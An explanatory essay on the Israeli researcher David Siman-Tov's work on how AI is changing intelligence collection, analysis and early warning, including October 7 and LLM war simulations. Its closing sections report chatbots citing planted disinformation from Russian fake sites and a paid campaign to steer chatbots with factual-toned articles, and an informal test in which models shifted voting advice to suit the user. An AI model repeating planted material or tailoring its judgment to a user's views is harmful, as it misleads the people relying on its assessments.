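# David Siman-Tov on artificial intelligence and the transformation of intelligence work

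## Who is David Siman-Tov, and why did they think intelligence work had to change?

David Siman-Tov is an Israeli researcher who studies intelligence agencies and how new technology affects their work. Siman-Tov served for twenty-five years in Israeli military intelligence, holds the reserve rank of lieutenant colonel and is now a senior researcher at the Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), a think tank in Tel Aviv, according to INSS's staff page, *David Siman-Tov*. Siman-Tov is also deputy head of the Institute for the Research of the Methodology of Intelligence and co-edits the journal *Intelligence in Theory and in Practice*. The journal's premise is that practitioners have the most to gain from a theory of intelligence and are best able to develop one, according to the Israeli Intelligence Community Commemoration and Heritage Center's *Intelligence in Theory and in Practices*.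 Much of Siman-Tov's recent work deals with influence campaigns, including a November 2026 report on foreign interference in Israeli social media before the election. Siman-Tov's writing on artificial intelligence (AI), including a 2020 article with Shmuel Even, grew out of an older complaint about how agencies organise themselves.

### The intelligence cycle

The complaint is about the intelligence cycle, the sequence that most agencies have followed since the Second World War. Suppose a defence minister wants to know whether a neighbouring army's exercise is cover for an attack. Intelligence headquarters turns the question into tasks for collection units, which gather raw information. One unit intercepts the army's radio traffic, another photographs its bases, and a third asks an informant whether officers' leave has been cancelled. Researchers in a separate unit then work out what the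 information means, which Israelis call intelligence research and English-speaking agencies call analysis. Their assessment goes to the minister, the "consumer", whose next question starts the cycle again.

Siman-Tov and Alon (2018), in *The Cybersphere Obligates and Facilitates a Revolution in Intelligence Affairs*, trace the model to the years between the world wars and name Sherman Kent, an American scholar and intelligence official, as its main proponent. Shapira and Siman-Tov (2022), in *Israeli Defense Intelligence (IDI)*, point out that the division of labour let each profession build its own doctrine and training. But it also caused friction. By the 1960s Israeli collectors and researchers had little direct contact, and strict secrecy between units slowed the research. Tensions grew after 1973, when military intelligence failed to give early warning of the Egyptian and Syrian attack.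 The commander of the signals intelligence unit blamed researchers who did not know Arab language and culture, and concluded that the service should focus on improving its raw information rather than its research.

### From "Intelligence 2.0" to a call for revolution

In "Intelligence 2.0" (2013), Siman-Tov and a co-author identified only as Ofer G. argued for breaking the cycle. They wanted collectors and researchers to stop passing items down a line and instead use new technology to produce knowledge together in shared digital spaces. They also reported that a former commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence and cyber unit, had called for "demolishing the walls" between that unit and the research agencies.

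The directorate's own leaders had reached a similar diagnosis. Aviv Kochavi, who headed Israeli military intelligence from 2010 to 2014, and Eran Ortal described the reform of those years in the Israel Defense Forces' (IDF's) *Ma'asei Aman*. They wrote that the cycle had stopped meeting intelligence needs by the end of the twentieth century, but that in 2011 few people, if any, could define the problem in those terms. Most senior officers thought the existing organisation was correct. Each unit built its own information systems, which made it hard to combine what they knew, and officers joked that the directorate was a "loose confederation". Because this account comes from the people in charge, it is good evidence that divisions between units existed and hindered their work, but weaker evidence for any particular replacement.

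One product of the reform was Tracebook, an internal social network modelled on Facebook, where collectors and researchers could form communities around a subject. By 2018, according to Siman-Tov and Alon, people inside the system were complaining that discussion on it was limited, and most knowledge still developed separately in each research organisation.

Siman-Tov and Alon therefore restated the argument in a stronger form. They borrowed the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn's idea of a paradigm, a shared picture of how a field works that its members give up only when anomalies build up into a crisis. They treated the intelligence cycle as the paradigm and traced the anomalies to what they called the cybersphere, meaning computers, networks, software, content and users.

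The cycle assumes that an agency can sift its material until it finds the "golden nugget", the information that reveals what the other side is doing. But an agency that draws on the internet cannot know how much information exists on a subject, or what share it already holds. The separation between collection units has also lost its physical basis, because units once specialised by wavelength or type of sensor and now everything arrives as bytes. Collectors and researchers search it with similar skills. A border does not keep the two sides apart either. A researcher who enters an online forum leaves traces there and may need a false identity, and breaking into a database to read it differs little from a covert attack. Events also move so fast that nobody can be sure of asking the right question at the start, and an orderly report may come too late to help.

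Siman-Tov had already studied this change in one branch of collection. In *HUMINT in the Cybernetic Era*, Tal and Siman-Tov (2015) asked whether human sources still matter to intelligence work when so much of life is online (HUMINT is short for human intelligence). They concluded that agents remain necessary, especially against groups such as Hamas and ISIS that leave few digital traces, and that handlers can now find and run sources remotely through invented online identities. But this weakens the bond between handler and source. An anonymous contact may be good enough for studying the mood of a society, but becomes a serious problem when lives depend on the information. Siman-Tov and Hershkovitz's 2017 article, *A Cooperative Approach between Intelligence and Policymakers at the National Level*, dealt with the other end of the intelligence cycle, where intelligence reaches policymakers.

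In 2018, Siman-Tov and Alon proposed a "Cybernetic Revolution in Intelligence Affairs". Agencies would form units around a problem instead of a type of source, and each unit would bring in whatever specialists it needed. Researchers would do much of the collection themselves, mainly from open sources. Agencies would exchange information and assessments with universities and companies, instead of mostly receiving them as they do at present.

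### How strong was the case?

The 2018 article's best evidence is its detail about working habits. Most researchers were still "emptying the magazine", or reading items in the order of priority that collectors had given them. The idea of giving every researcher access to both the internet and classified databases had circulated in Israel since the early 2000s, yet researchers still did not fully use it. Oddly, researchers would write up open-source material they found on the web before the collection unit responsible for it had distributed it. Joint forums, tried in the first half of the 2000s, had lapsed after a few years.

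These observations show waste, but not that it led to a missed warning or a bad decision, and Siman-Tov and Alon do not compare the results of joint units with those of separate ones. They concede that agencies continued to succeed, particularly in operational and tactical work, and see this success as the main reason there was no sense of crisis. They think secrecy adds to the problem because outsiders who see only a "black box" cannot press for change. They note that the large reforms of the past followed disasters: the 1973 war in Israel, and in the United States the attacks of September 2001 and the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons. That history makes complacency plausible, but agencies would also have continued to succeed if the old arrangement still worked reasonably well, and the article's evidence cannot distinguish between these explanations.

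The analogies with failed companies do not settle whether intelligence work had to change. In one footnote, Siman-Tov and Alon write that Kodak and Blockbuster collapsed because they did not adapt to the digital age, and that BlackBerry lost its dominance because it fixated on the design of its device. They chose these examples after the fact and did not compare them with firms that kept their structure and survived, or that reorganised and failed anyway. They also want to show that adopting a technology is not enough without changing the organisation, and a firm that adapted too little to the technology itself is not a clear example of that. A bigger difference is that Kodak's customers could buy from someone else, while a prime minister has no rival Unit 8200 to turn to. This difference supports one part of the argument, because an agency with no sales to lose could fall behind for years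 without noticing, but it gives no reason to expect that the agency would then collapse as Kodak did.

Removing barriers also carries a risk that people who share one space will come to share the same mistake. The Argaman Institute's *Strategic Agenda Chapter 6* (2024) partly reflects this concern, calling for a framework for political and strategic research outside the military and for diversity among collection sources. Siman-Tov has also addressed independent checking in *The Devil's Advocate*, a 2023 book written with David Sternberg and Doron Matza about the body within military intelligence that supervises its assessments, which Michael (2024) reviews in *Intelligence Supervision*. An agency can combine joint work with independent challenge, but it has to design for both.

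Siman-Tov's later account is less dramatic than the 2018 article. Shapira and Siman-Tov describe a joint unit of collectors and researchers that began work in 2008 in one building, where everyone could see the raw information. The "red core" came later, as a team that brings the two professions together around one defined question about an adversary. One such team was working on Iran's nuclear programme around 2021. A joint facility of collectors and researchers also operated during the May 2021 campaign in Gaza. The method spread gradually from targeting and tactical intelligence, where combat had forced cooperation, and the theory came afterwards. So Siman-Tov was right about the direction of change, but agencies were able to move that way in small steps, without first replacing their whole understanding of the job. As of early 2022, the directorate still had separate collection and research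 units, the cycle had not disappeared, and Shapira and Siman-Tov could not say whether the reforms had improved the intelligence.

### Three waves of AI

AI was only a small part of the 2018 article. Siman-Tov and Alon expected AI and data-fusion technology to make a significant part of core collection and research work redundant, including sorting information by subject and looking for clusters in it. People would move from searching for information to checking its quality. In *Research in the Intelligence Community in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Siman-Tov and Even (2020) were more specific about the technology and more cautious about predicting job losses. They did not expect AI to replace researchers for at least a decade.

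Their account of what AI is relied on DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, and in particular on an article by John Launchbury, who directed its Information Innovation Office. Launchbury's *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence* (DARPA, 2017) divides the field into three waves.

In the first wave, experts write down what they know as rules, and the computer works out the consequences. Launchbury's example is tax software. Such programs follow a chain of logic reliably but handle the physical world poorly, and they do not learn. Highnam (2019), representing DARPA before the US Senate, pointed out that the rules are also expensive because someone has to write each one by hand.

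The second wave learns statistical patterns from examples. A neural network passes data through layers of calculation, and its first answers are wrong because its settings start out random. Training compares each answer with the right one and adjusts the settings slightly, perhaps 50,000 or 100,000 times, until the network can separate one face from another. Launchbury illustrated the gain with DARPA's desert race for driverless cars. In 2004 no car got further than eight miles along a course of about 150. A year later, after teams had turned to machine learning and other probabilistic methods, five cars finished. But second-wave systems are, in Launchbury's phrase, "statistically impressive, but individually unreliable". An engineer could overlay a picture of a panda with a pattern too faint for a person to see, and the system would label it a gibbon with 99% certainty.

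The third wave was still a research programme. DARPA hoped for systems that could model how things in the world work, learn from one or two examples and explain their results. To recognise a handwritten digit, such a system might use a model of how the hand moves to write it. Highnam (2018), in *DARPA Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, labelled the three waves "describe", "recognize" and "explain".

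Siman-Tov and Even compared the three on four abilities that they took from Launchbury:

| Wave | Perceiving | Learning | Abstracting | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: handwritten rules | Low | None | None | High |
| Second: statistical learning | High | High | Low | Low |
| Third: models of context | High | High | Medium | High |

Perceiving means taking in information from outside the machine, and learning means applying examples to new circumstances. Abstracting means carrying knowledge found at one level up to another, which creates new meanings. *Powerful But Limited*, a set of slides from Arati Prabhakar's time as DARPA's director, defines reasoning, the last column, as the ability to plan and decide. Siman-Tov and Even describe it as "clarity of causality", and ask how far a user can understand the link between the raw data and the machine's conclusion. That is closer to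 explainability, which is how far a person can learn why a system reached its conclusion. A program might have either property without the other, for example by planning well in steps that nobody can follow.

Their example is a second-wave system that identifies a Russian-made T-72 tank in a photograph. It adapts Launchbury's example of a cat, which a person recognises by its ears, paws and fur. A researcher would point to the tank's silhouette, tracks, 125 mm gun and reactive armour. The system, which has learned from a huge pool of pictures, can output only the result of a calculation, that this is very probably a T-72. A first-wave program could list the rules it had applied, but someone would first have had to write them, and it would struggle to find the gun in the picture.

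The missing explanation matters to a researcher because the system's answer may depend on the wrong feature. If the system recognises the tank by its gun, its answer should hold when the tank moves to another country. If it relies on the desert behind the tank, because most of its training pictures had a desert in them, the answer may fail there, and a high probability does not show which feature it used. Siman-Tov and Even counted the inability to explain findings and poor processing of human language as main obstacles to using AI in strategic research, and they hoped the third wave would remove both. Large language models, which train on large amounts of text and can answer questions, translate, summarise and write, came into wide use after their article and do not fit neatly into the table. They learn statistically, like second-wave systems, but they can take up a task from a few examples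 and give reasons in plain words, though those reasons may not be what produced the answer.

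## What can AI do for collection, analysis and early warning?

In 2020 Siman-Tov and Even listed more than a dozen ways AI might help intelligence research. They wrote that AI "may" or "could" do most of these things, and warned that some of the technology was not yet good enough. They also drew heavily on other people's work, above all a report by the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which does research for the US Congress. Many of the uses consist of sorting large amounts of material, combining material from different sources, or detecting departures from a usual pattern.

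### Sorting, combining and spotting anomalies

Sorting matters because agencies collect far more than anyone can look at. In an example Siman-Tov and Even took from CRS, the US Army flies more than 11,000 drones, whose footage exceeds three seasons of National Football League games in high definition. The Defense Department did not have the staff to go through it. A second-wave system can learn from labelled pictures what a military convoy looks like, then score every new image for how likely it is to contain one. The analyst starts with the highest-scoring images. This saves a great deal of time, but if the system scores an important image too low, probably nobody will look at it.

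Data fusion combines information from different sources about the same thing. Suppose a satellite photographs a tank battalion, an intercepted call reveals where it is going, and a pilot reports hitting four of its tanks. A fusion system links all three items to the same battalion. In the example Siman-Tov and Even take from an Israeli news report, the system displays how much of the enemy's force the army has destroyed and how much remains. It can also mark where information is missing or out of date, so collectors know what to look for next. But this works only if agencies connect their databases, which they are reluctant to do, partly for security and partly because they compete with each other.

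A system spots anomalies by learning what is normal and flagging departures from it. *From Traffic Analysis to Artificial Intelligence*, by three Unit 8200 officers who sign only as G., G. and L., describes how their data centre does this. Analysts used to go through hundreds of data points about a target by hand. Now a tool marks the dates on which the target's behaviour changed, and they start there. With another tool, the analyst enters known examples connected to terrorist cells, and the system returns others that behaved similarly. The analyst then marks which results were useful, which improves the next batch. The officers expect such a system to be more precise than most experts working by hand, but they give no figures.

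### From anomalies to early warning

Israeli intelligence was looking for anomalies long before it had AI. In *How Did Early Warning of War Disappear from Israel's Security Concept?*, a chapter of a 2025 book in Hebrew, Guterman, Siman-Tov and Eiran describe the method of "telltale signs". In February 1960 military intelligence intercepted an Egyptian order but failed to notice two divisions moving deep into Sinai. In the years that followed it tracked armoured divisions, air forces and bottlenecks such as bridging equipment, which an army has to bring up before it can cross a canal. People chose each sign and could explain why it mattered. A learning system can track thousands of variables, including some that nobody thought to list, but it may not be able to show why a change in one of them is important.

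Siman-Tov and Even hoped that machines would help with three kinds of warning:

- **War:** The system would detect unusual activity by an enemy and show how the signs relate to each other and to earlier occurrences.
- **Unrest:** It would notice rising discontent in a country, as before the Arab Spring. Here they cite a programme that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, launched in 2011 to anticipate riots, political crises, disease outbreaks and similar events from public data.
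- **Terrorism:** It would find signs of preparation in online activity and connect known suspects with people whom nobody had suspected. It might also give quick notice that a wave of violence such as the second intifada, the Palestinian uprising that began in 2000, had started.

Their most interesting example contrasts how an analyst and a machine would judge the chance of an uprising. The analyst reasons about causes. If food prices have doubled but the army is loyal, the opposition is divided and people remember how the last protest ended, the analyst might conclude that the regime is safe. The machine instead checks whether the data depart from the country's norm, for example because strikes have spread to new towns, and whether the pattern resembles what came before past uprisings. If both are true, it raises an alert, even when the analyst has good reasons to expect calm.

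AI is attractive because it does not start from the analyst's theory. Siman-Tov and Even took from CRS the idea that it could reduce human errors, such as clinging to the first information received, groupthink and overvaluing whatever supports one's view. A statistical alert would then be a check on the human assessment. They add that people can still pass their own bias to the machine through the data they choose to give it.

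A bigger difficulty is that anomalies are far more common than uprisings. Suppose a system monitors fifty countries, and one uprising begins among them every ten months. The system detects nine out of ten uprisings and raises a false alarm in only 5% of the monthly checks on quiet countries. Over ten months it makes 500 checks, which produce about 25 false alarms and, most likely, one true one. A leader who acted on every alert would nearly always be wrong. An alert is therefore a reason to look more closely at a country, and an analyst still has to reason about causes to work out whether it means anything.

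### Is every war unique?

Siman-Tov and Even raised the main objection to their own proposal, which is that second-wave systems learn from many examples, but "every war is a unique case", so there is no representative sample from which to predict when the next one will break out. They also pointed out that finding a correlation does not reveal its cause. A system might find that arson attacks increase with the temperature, but this may be because fields burn more easily in summer or because an organisation is planning its attacks for that season, and the two call for different responses. *Man versus Machine*, a Hebrew article about generative AI and nuclear war from the Israeli military's publishing house, Maarachot, also treats scarce and poor data as a basic obstacle to using AI in security.

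The objection holds for the part of the uprising example that involves looking for likeness to past wars, since a system needs past wars to learn from. It is much weaker against looking for anomalies, which mainly requires examples of normal life. An agency that watches an army every day has plenty of those, and its system can learn how often a brigade leaves its base or how much its radio operators talk without any data from a war. Unrest and terrorist attacks are also far more frequent than wars between states. Siman-Tov and Even support their point by citing *Superforecasting*, by Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner, on the failure of statistical tools to catch on among American strategic analysts. But much of that book is about people who forecast one-off political events well by estimating probabilities and revising them, so it does not show that statistical thinking fails for unique events.

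Evidence that an army is behaving strangely does not establish that it will attack. The historian Azar Gat (2026) makes this case in *What Explains the Surprise of October 7?*, a review of a book on the attack that Siman-Tov edited with Ofer Guterman. Gat counts a dozen wars in the twentieth century that opened with a strategic surprise, and in every one the surprise worked. The victims often knew that large forces were massing on their border, but they decided that it was an exercise, that the other side was afraid of being attacked, or that it was bluffing to win concessions. Each explanation was reasonable at the time, and the true signs stood out only afterwards. An anomaly detector would have confirmed what these governments already knew, but it would not have shown them which explanation was right.

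Siman-Tov and Guterman had already disputed Gat's conclusion in their introduction to the book, which Maarachot published. They accept that successful warnings are few, but give the American and British warning before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 as an example. Gat replies that it is the only example. Relying on a book by the journalist Bob Woodward, Gat attributes the warning to information from inside the Kremlin that the United States had held since late 2021, and adds that Ukraine refused to believe it almost to the end. Gat's account is a problem for the case Siman-Tov and Alon made in 2018 against searching for a "golden nugget", because it credits the successful warning to one.

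Gat's count may make warning look more hopeless than it is, because it omits any attack that was called off after the target noticed the threat and mobilised. Gat accepts that warning is a matter of degree. In 1973 Israeli intelligence judged that war was unlikely, but it had a full picture of the Syrian forces facing the Golan Heights. The army therefore sent an armoured brigade there in the week before the war, and Gat is certain that the Golan would otherwise have fallen. AI could help produce that kind of picture faster and keep it current, even if it could not reveal what the Syrian president had decided.

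### Giving a language model the intelligence from 1973

Large language models weaken the objection in a different way. They are trained on text about armies, politics and much else, so they do not depend on a short table of past wars and can reason about a situation someone describes to them. Siman-Tov's main texts on AI predate ChatGPT, but two other Israeli researchers tested this possibility in 2023.

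In *Yom Kippur War*, Brun and Shwartz-Altshuler had ChatGPT act as a national intelligence analyst. They ran three series of about ten simulations each. One used the intelligence from before Pearl Harbor in 1941, one used the intelligence from before the Egyptian and Syrian attack of October 1973, and one used an invented case in which a missile fired from Syria hits Israel in 2014. To keep the model from recognising the Yom Kippur War and recalling its outcome, the researchers removed the names of countries and organisations and built an imaginary world with similar conditions. They described this world to the model, gave it raw intelligence in stages, and asked at each stage what the information meant. They also varied the simulations, for instance by adding irrelevant items, to test how it performed.

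Given the 1973 material, the model judged that war was becoming more likely and recommended immediate defensive measures, though it did not warn that war would start the next day. Across the simulations, it detected when new information contradicted an expert's assessment, whether that information was alarming or reassuring. For example, it lowered its estimate after receiving reassuring information even when the expert was alarmed. Brun and Shwartz-Altshuler think this is its main advantage over people, who tend to form a theory and then explain away whatever does not fit. A user can also run the same evidence several times under different theories. Brun and Shwartz-Altshuler rated the model's work as comparable to that of an analyst with several years' experience, but they worried that it could get stuck in familiar patterns or make false connections based on its past "experience".

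The result is encouraging, especially since current models are much stronger than those of 2023, but it is weak evidence that AI would have prevented the surprise. The researchers relied on their own judgement to compare the model with an experienced analyst, and they do not describe any analysts who worked through the same material. Changing the names may not disguise the case enough, because a surprise attack by two neighbours on a third still resembles 1973. People who know how a war began also know which reports mattered, which can affect what they give the model to read.

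A harder test would include a false alarm. In May 1973, according to Guterman and colleagues, Israeli intelligence correctly judged that war was not imminent, and this success made its leaders more confident in the months before October. A useful system would have to rate the risk of war as low in May and raise that rating in the autumn. Brun and Shwartz-Altshuler's finding about reassuring information suggests that a model might do this, but they did not report a test on these two cases.

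Another solution is to use a war that the model cannot have read about. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, examined how models reasoned about the early stages of the 2026 Middle East conflict, which began after the training data of the leading models ended. This deals with the problem of memory much better than changing names does, but it covers only one war. A language model may be able to reason about the next war without a large sample of past ones, but a prime minister would still need a sample to know how often its warnings are right.

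### Translation and hidden meanings

Siman-Tov changed position most quickly on machine translation. In 2020, Siman-Tov and Even hoped that it would let researchers read foreign material directly instead of waiting for collection units to process it. They credited this idea to the intelligence company Recorded Future. But they wrote that machine translation was not yet accurate enough. They quoted the neurolinguist Yosef Grodzinsky, who said that industry had not built machines that could even translate properly, and they added that hardly anyone would rely on Google Translate for a legal document. They described Google's system as statistical machine translation, although Google had begun moving to neural networks in 2016.

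Eighteen months later, Siman-Tov (2022) gave a very different account in *How Artificial Intelligence Is Transforming Israeli Intelligence Collection*, published in The National Interest. He wrote that neural networks now translated Arabic and Persian into Hebrew with high accuracy, and that analysts no longer depended on the collection units for access to raw material. Military intelligence was starting to give up some of its human translators and had assigned other staff to train the machines. He gave no error rates or staff numbers, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from better software and how much from the agency's greater willingness to use it.

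G. and colleagues, officers from Unit 8200, support the general direction but make it sound more difficult. Commercial systems did not suit the languages and situations that mattered to them, so their people spent thousands of hours labelling training data. They insist that they do not want to replace people, but one of their stated aims is to gradually replace some of the functions people perform. Linguists become "language experts", who train the machine and handle what it cannot. The officers also argue that someone who reads even a perfect transcript does not hear the tone of voice and may not know the religious or cultural reference that gives a sentence its meaning.

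Spoken Arabic was a particular problem for Unit 8200, which built its own language model to deal with it, according to an investigation by The Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Mekomit that The Jerusalem Post summarised in early 2025. Most Arabic models had learned from formal written Arabic, which differs greatly from what people say on the phone, and the internet does not contain enough transcripts of private calls to fill the gap. The unit therefore trained its model on intercepted calls and messages, mainly in Palestinian and Lebanese dialects. One source put the training data at about 100 billion words. The unit wanted a chatbot that could answer questions about the people under surveillance. One source said that, besides preventing attacks, the unit's tools could help to track human rights activists and Palestinian construction in the West Bank. The model was still in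 training in the second half of 2024, and the investigation did not establish whether the unit ever used it.

Siman-Tov and Even set a harder standard than translation. To judge an enemy's intentions, a researcher has to understand leaders' speeches and conversations, and in 2020 they wrote that machines could not correctly understand double meanings, hints, subtext, jokes or innuendo. As a general statement, this is no longer true. Current language models can usually explain a pun or recognise a polite sentence as a threat. They can also keep up a demanding conversation. In *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?*, Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton (2026) report that four commercial models took the college's oral examination in strategic thinking in early 2026, answering questions from faculty panels in unscripted dialogue, and that all four passed without having received the core course materials.

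Examiners, however, write questions to be understood, while two commanders who suspect that someone is listening try to hide their meaning and may rely on a nickname or a shared memory that appears in no training data. Human analysts face the same difficulty, but some have learned part of this background by following the same two people for years. A model trained on the intercepts could also acquire some of it, which is one reason Unit 8200's project may be more relevant to this limit than an examination is.

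### Summarising and asking questions

In 2022 Siman-Tov also said that machines could not yet summarise the insights of research or ask questions well enough. The first limit has largely gone, as language models are now routinely used to summarise. Ynetnews' *Like ChatGPT, only secret* describes Genie, a chatbot the Israeli military has built for its closed network. It answers commanders' free-form questions, summarises events and picks out the main points. A commander who wanted to know which unit first raided Gaza's Al-Shifa Hospital would previously have had to search several systems.

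Genie uses retrieval-augmented generation. When a commander types a question, the system searches the military's approved sources for relevant passages. It gives these to a language model, which writes an answer from them and adds references so that the reader can check it. The military therefore did not have to train a model from scratch, and new reports become available to Genie as soon as they enter the database. But if the search misses an important report, the summary may still read well, and the references won't help the reader notice the omission. At the time of the article, Genie was a trial version that its developers did not yet fully trust for decisions.

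AI's ability to ask questions is harder to assess. A current model can produce twenty follow-up questions about a report, so taken literally this limit no longer holds either. But an agency most needs the question its own analysts have failed to ask, and the Israeli examples do not test whether AI can supply it. Commanders put the questions to Genie, and researchers decided what to ask at each stage of the Yom Kippur simulations.

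## What can go wrong when agencies rely on AI?

A system that is usually right can be more dangerous to an agency than one that often fails, because people stop checking it. Siman-Tov and Even took this point from CRS and put it first among the risks they listed in 2020. They added that people make the problem worse by saying that a computer "learns" or "draws conclusions". If the computer can also hold a human-like conversation, users may credit it with abilities it does not have.

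Suppose an analyst compares a tool's first fifty translations with a linguist's and finds nothing wrong. Checking more feels like a waste of time, so the analyst stops. A month later the agency starts listening to people who speak a different dialect, and the tool turns "we postponed the visit" into "we prepared the visit", which reads as smoothly as the correct translations did.

There is some evidence of this pattern among office workers. Avi Blizovsky (2026), in *Democracy in Danger*, describes a 2025 survey of 319 people by researchers from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University. Those who trusted AI more also reported less critical thinking. But this is a correlation in self-reported data, and people may trust AI most with easy tasks, which need less thought.

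Language models add to the danger when they guess instead of declining to answer. One way to measure this is to take the factual questions a model failed to answer correctly and count how often it gave a wrong answer rather than declining.

Two models could each answer 80 out of 100 questions correctly but differ in how often they guess on the other 20. A model that guesses on 60% of those would get 12 wrong and decline 8, while one that guesses on only 5% would get one wrong and decline 19. An analyst who receives 92 confident answers from the first model, 12 of them false, may not be able to tell from the wording which ones to check. An agency choosing a model should therefore consider how often it guesses, as well as how many questions it answers correctly.

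### Did reliance on technology contribute to October 7?

When Hamas attacked Israel from Gaza on October 7, 2023, one of the world's most technologically advanced intelligence services had given no warning. Some critics blamed the technology. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF increases use of AI for Hamas target acquisition as war continues* (2024) summarised a report that the emphasis on technology had eroded Unit 8200's "culture of warning", in which even low-level analysts could easily brief top commanders. Sources told The Jerusalem Post that both the intelligence command and Southern Command, which is responsible for the Gaza border, were "obsessed" with technology. A former Unit 8200 official cited in Lawfare suggested that the unit had strayed from analysis and prioritised developing technology and adding information to a shared pool.

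On the night before the attack, Israeli intelligence was monitoring the phones of the Nukhba, Hamas's assault force. According to Israel Hayom's *The errors made by the IDF didn't begin on October 7* (2024), an officer identified as Colonel A. asked Unit 8200 and the Shin Bet, the domestic security service, about these phones. Both answered firmly that the force was going about its routine. Southern Command's warning model did not indicate a raid either. Colonel A. told the head of the command that Hamas was more alert than usual, but that the reason was unclear. The lower ranks of the Nukhba really were following their usual routine during those hours, and their phones could not show what their commanders had decided.

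Israel National News reported that the Gaza Division had its own warning model, but that it did not include the possibility of a large-scale Hamas raid. The technology is hard to separate from the assumptions behind it in this case, because people choose the scenarios for such a model, and those who do not expect an invasion are unlikely to include one.

Most Israeli accounts treat that disbelief as central to the failure. Intelligence sources presenting the military's own probes told The Jerusalem Post that the whole system, including the Shin Bet and the political leadership, had failed mainly by not considering that Hamas might attempt a mass invasion. Hamas had come close to invading three times, in April 2022, October 2022 and April 2023, but Israeli intelligence learned of this only during the war, from captured documents and prisoners. Ynet's *There were 5 warning signs the night before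 the Hamas invasion* reports that officials used entrenched assumptions to explain away the signs and made no structured assessment of them.

In the book that Siman-Tov edited with Guterman, Yossi Kuperwasser traces the assumptions to intelligence officials' beliefs that Hamas had suffered a heavy blow in the fighting of May 2021, could no longer use attack tunnels because of a new underground wall, and was trying to improve living standards in Gaza to stabilise its rule. Uri Bar-Joseph argues in the same book that the belief that Hamas "is deterred" removed a large attack from the list of collection priorities, although smaller threats, such as the capture of one or two villages, stayed on it. Collectors were therefore less likely to find evidence that the belief was wrong. In *Redefining vigilance*, Baram and Ben Israel (2025) look beyond intelligence and blame a breakdown in several parts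 of Israel's security doctrine, which had not adapted to changes in the threat.

Technology can also weaken warning without anyone trusting a machine's judgement. Tzachi Davidi, who served in Unit 8200, describes a case of this in *Civilian Disruption, Military Intelligence* (2025), another chapter of the same book. In the old system, one officer was solely responsible for the quality, accuracy and timing of each report the unit sent out. Email and shared platforms let people bypass that process and discuss intelligence with almost anyone. Before the attack, junior soldiers and officers in Unit 8200 discussed Hamas's invasion plan by email with senior intelligence officers at the division and the command, while the unit's own senior commanders were not involved.

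A Unit 8200 sergeant known as "V" wrote one of these emails, which IDA, an American defence research institute, quotes in its study of the failure. V wrote that Hamas forces had practised the plan, and that it was "no longer a plan only on paper". So a junior analyst could still reach senior officers, which complicates the claim that the culture of warning had been lost. But an email did not carry the formal responsibility that a report did. After the attack, Israelis argued over whether Unit 8200 was supposed to give warning or only to put information into a "pool" for researchers to search.

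This is awkward for Siman-Tov, who had argued since 2013 for less separation between collectors and researchers. The military's investigation also found that the abundance of information had made it less clear which of them was responsible for what. But Davidi complains that the directorate adopted civilian tools and methods without enough critical examination or correction. That is a reason to settle who must raise the alarm before the old barriers are removed, though not necessarily to keep them.

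Siman-Tov's own explanation of the October 7 intelligence failure gives technology a secondary role. In their 2025 chapter, Guterman and colleagues list explanations that others had offered, including overreliance on technology, neglect of human sources and open media, and a false sense of "intelligence superiority" that came from a wealth of intimate information and reduced people's doubts. But they see a deeper cause in how the service's main task changed. From the 1990s, finding targets and supporting operations gradually replaced warning of war, and this shift peaked just before October 7. On this view, an agency's purpose in building its tools matters more than the technology itself. A service that concentrates on targets may become very good at locating a Hamas commander's house while paying less attention to whether he is about to start a war.

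I find no case in this evidence of an analyst who accepted an AI system's verdict that Hamas would not attack.

The failure is therefore weak evidence of the overreliance that Siman-Tov and Even described. It is better evidence that an agency's tools reflect the agency's own assumptions. More technology might even have helped, since an investigation cited by Israel National News found that the conclusion might have been different if someone had put the accumulated warnings on a single map.

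### Can a machine correct an analyst's bias?

In 2020 Siman-Tov and Even hoped that AI would counter anchoring and groupthink, unless people fed it slanted data. Jacob Nagel, a former acting head of Israel's National Security Council, argues similarly in The Jerusalem Post's *The truth about AI in IDF systems after Gaza war accusations* (2026) that AI can find gaps between the available information and the official assessment, and so reduce the risk of errors like those that may have contributed to October 7. Such a system could have flagged the conflict between the sergeant's email and the assessment that Hamas was deterred.

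But the exception that Siman-Tov and Even allowed for is a large one, because data can be slanted unintentionally. If an agency believes that Hamas is deterred, it collects less intelligence on Hamas's plans for a large attack. A system that learns from the resulting reports will detect few signs of such an attack. Its output then appears to confirm the agency's belief independently, although that belief shaped the reports.

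Language models can also bring their own biases. *Does Israel Need a National Language Model?* (Sobelman and Genkin, 2025) points out that Israel relies on foreign models and the narratives embedded in them. Models may adapt to the user as well. Before Israel's 2026 election, the columnist Keren Shahar asked four leading models how to vote. Their answers were polite and cautious when the user was anonymous, but became confident about the right choice once the models had information about who was asking. This was an informal test, and a model may reasonably give more specific advice when it has details about the user. But adapting in this way would be harmful if the model was supposed to challenge an analyst whose beliefs it had learned over months of conversation. An agency could test for this by giving a model the same evidence several times, changing only the opinion the supposed user expresses,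 and checking whether the model's assessment changes.

### Planted information and forgeries

AI needs large databases, and an enemy can add material to some of them. Siman-Tov and Even warned that false material planted in open sources could corrupt an AI system's output. With a language model, such material can enter the training data, or the model can retrieve it later when it searches the web to answer a question.

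A Russian network called Pravda appears to have tried this on a large scale. According to Ynet's *From Russia to Iran*, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found that the network had created more than 150 fake ones. Few people visited them, but Gemini, ChatGPT and Copilot all cited their disinformation. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) doubt that deliberate manipulation explains such citations. In a small analysis, they found that chatbots referred to Kremlin-linked sites only occasionally, and they attribute those references to gaps in the information available on a subject.

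Intelligence analysts often ask AI about subjects with little reliable text about them, such as a new militia or a village near a border. An enemy who wants to mislead them may only need to be the only one who has written about that village.

Israel has paid for its own campaign to influence chatbots. *Israel Funds AI Chatbot Manipulation Campaign to Influence Gaza War Narratives* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, describes a $46.5 million contract with a firm owned by Brad Parscale, who published hundreds of pro-Israel articles for this purpose. Parscale's team found that AI platforms were most likely to pick up well-sourced, tightly organised text in a factual tone, according to Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026). A filter that looks for angry or crude propaganda would probably miss such text.

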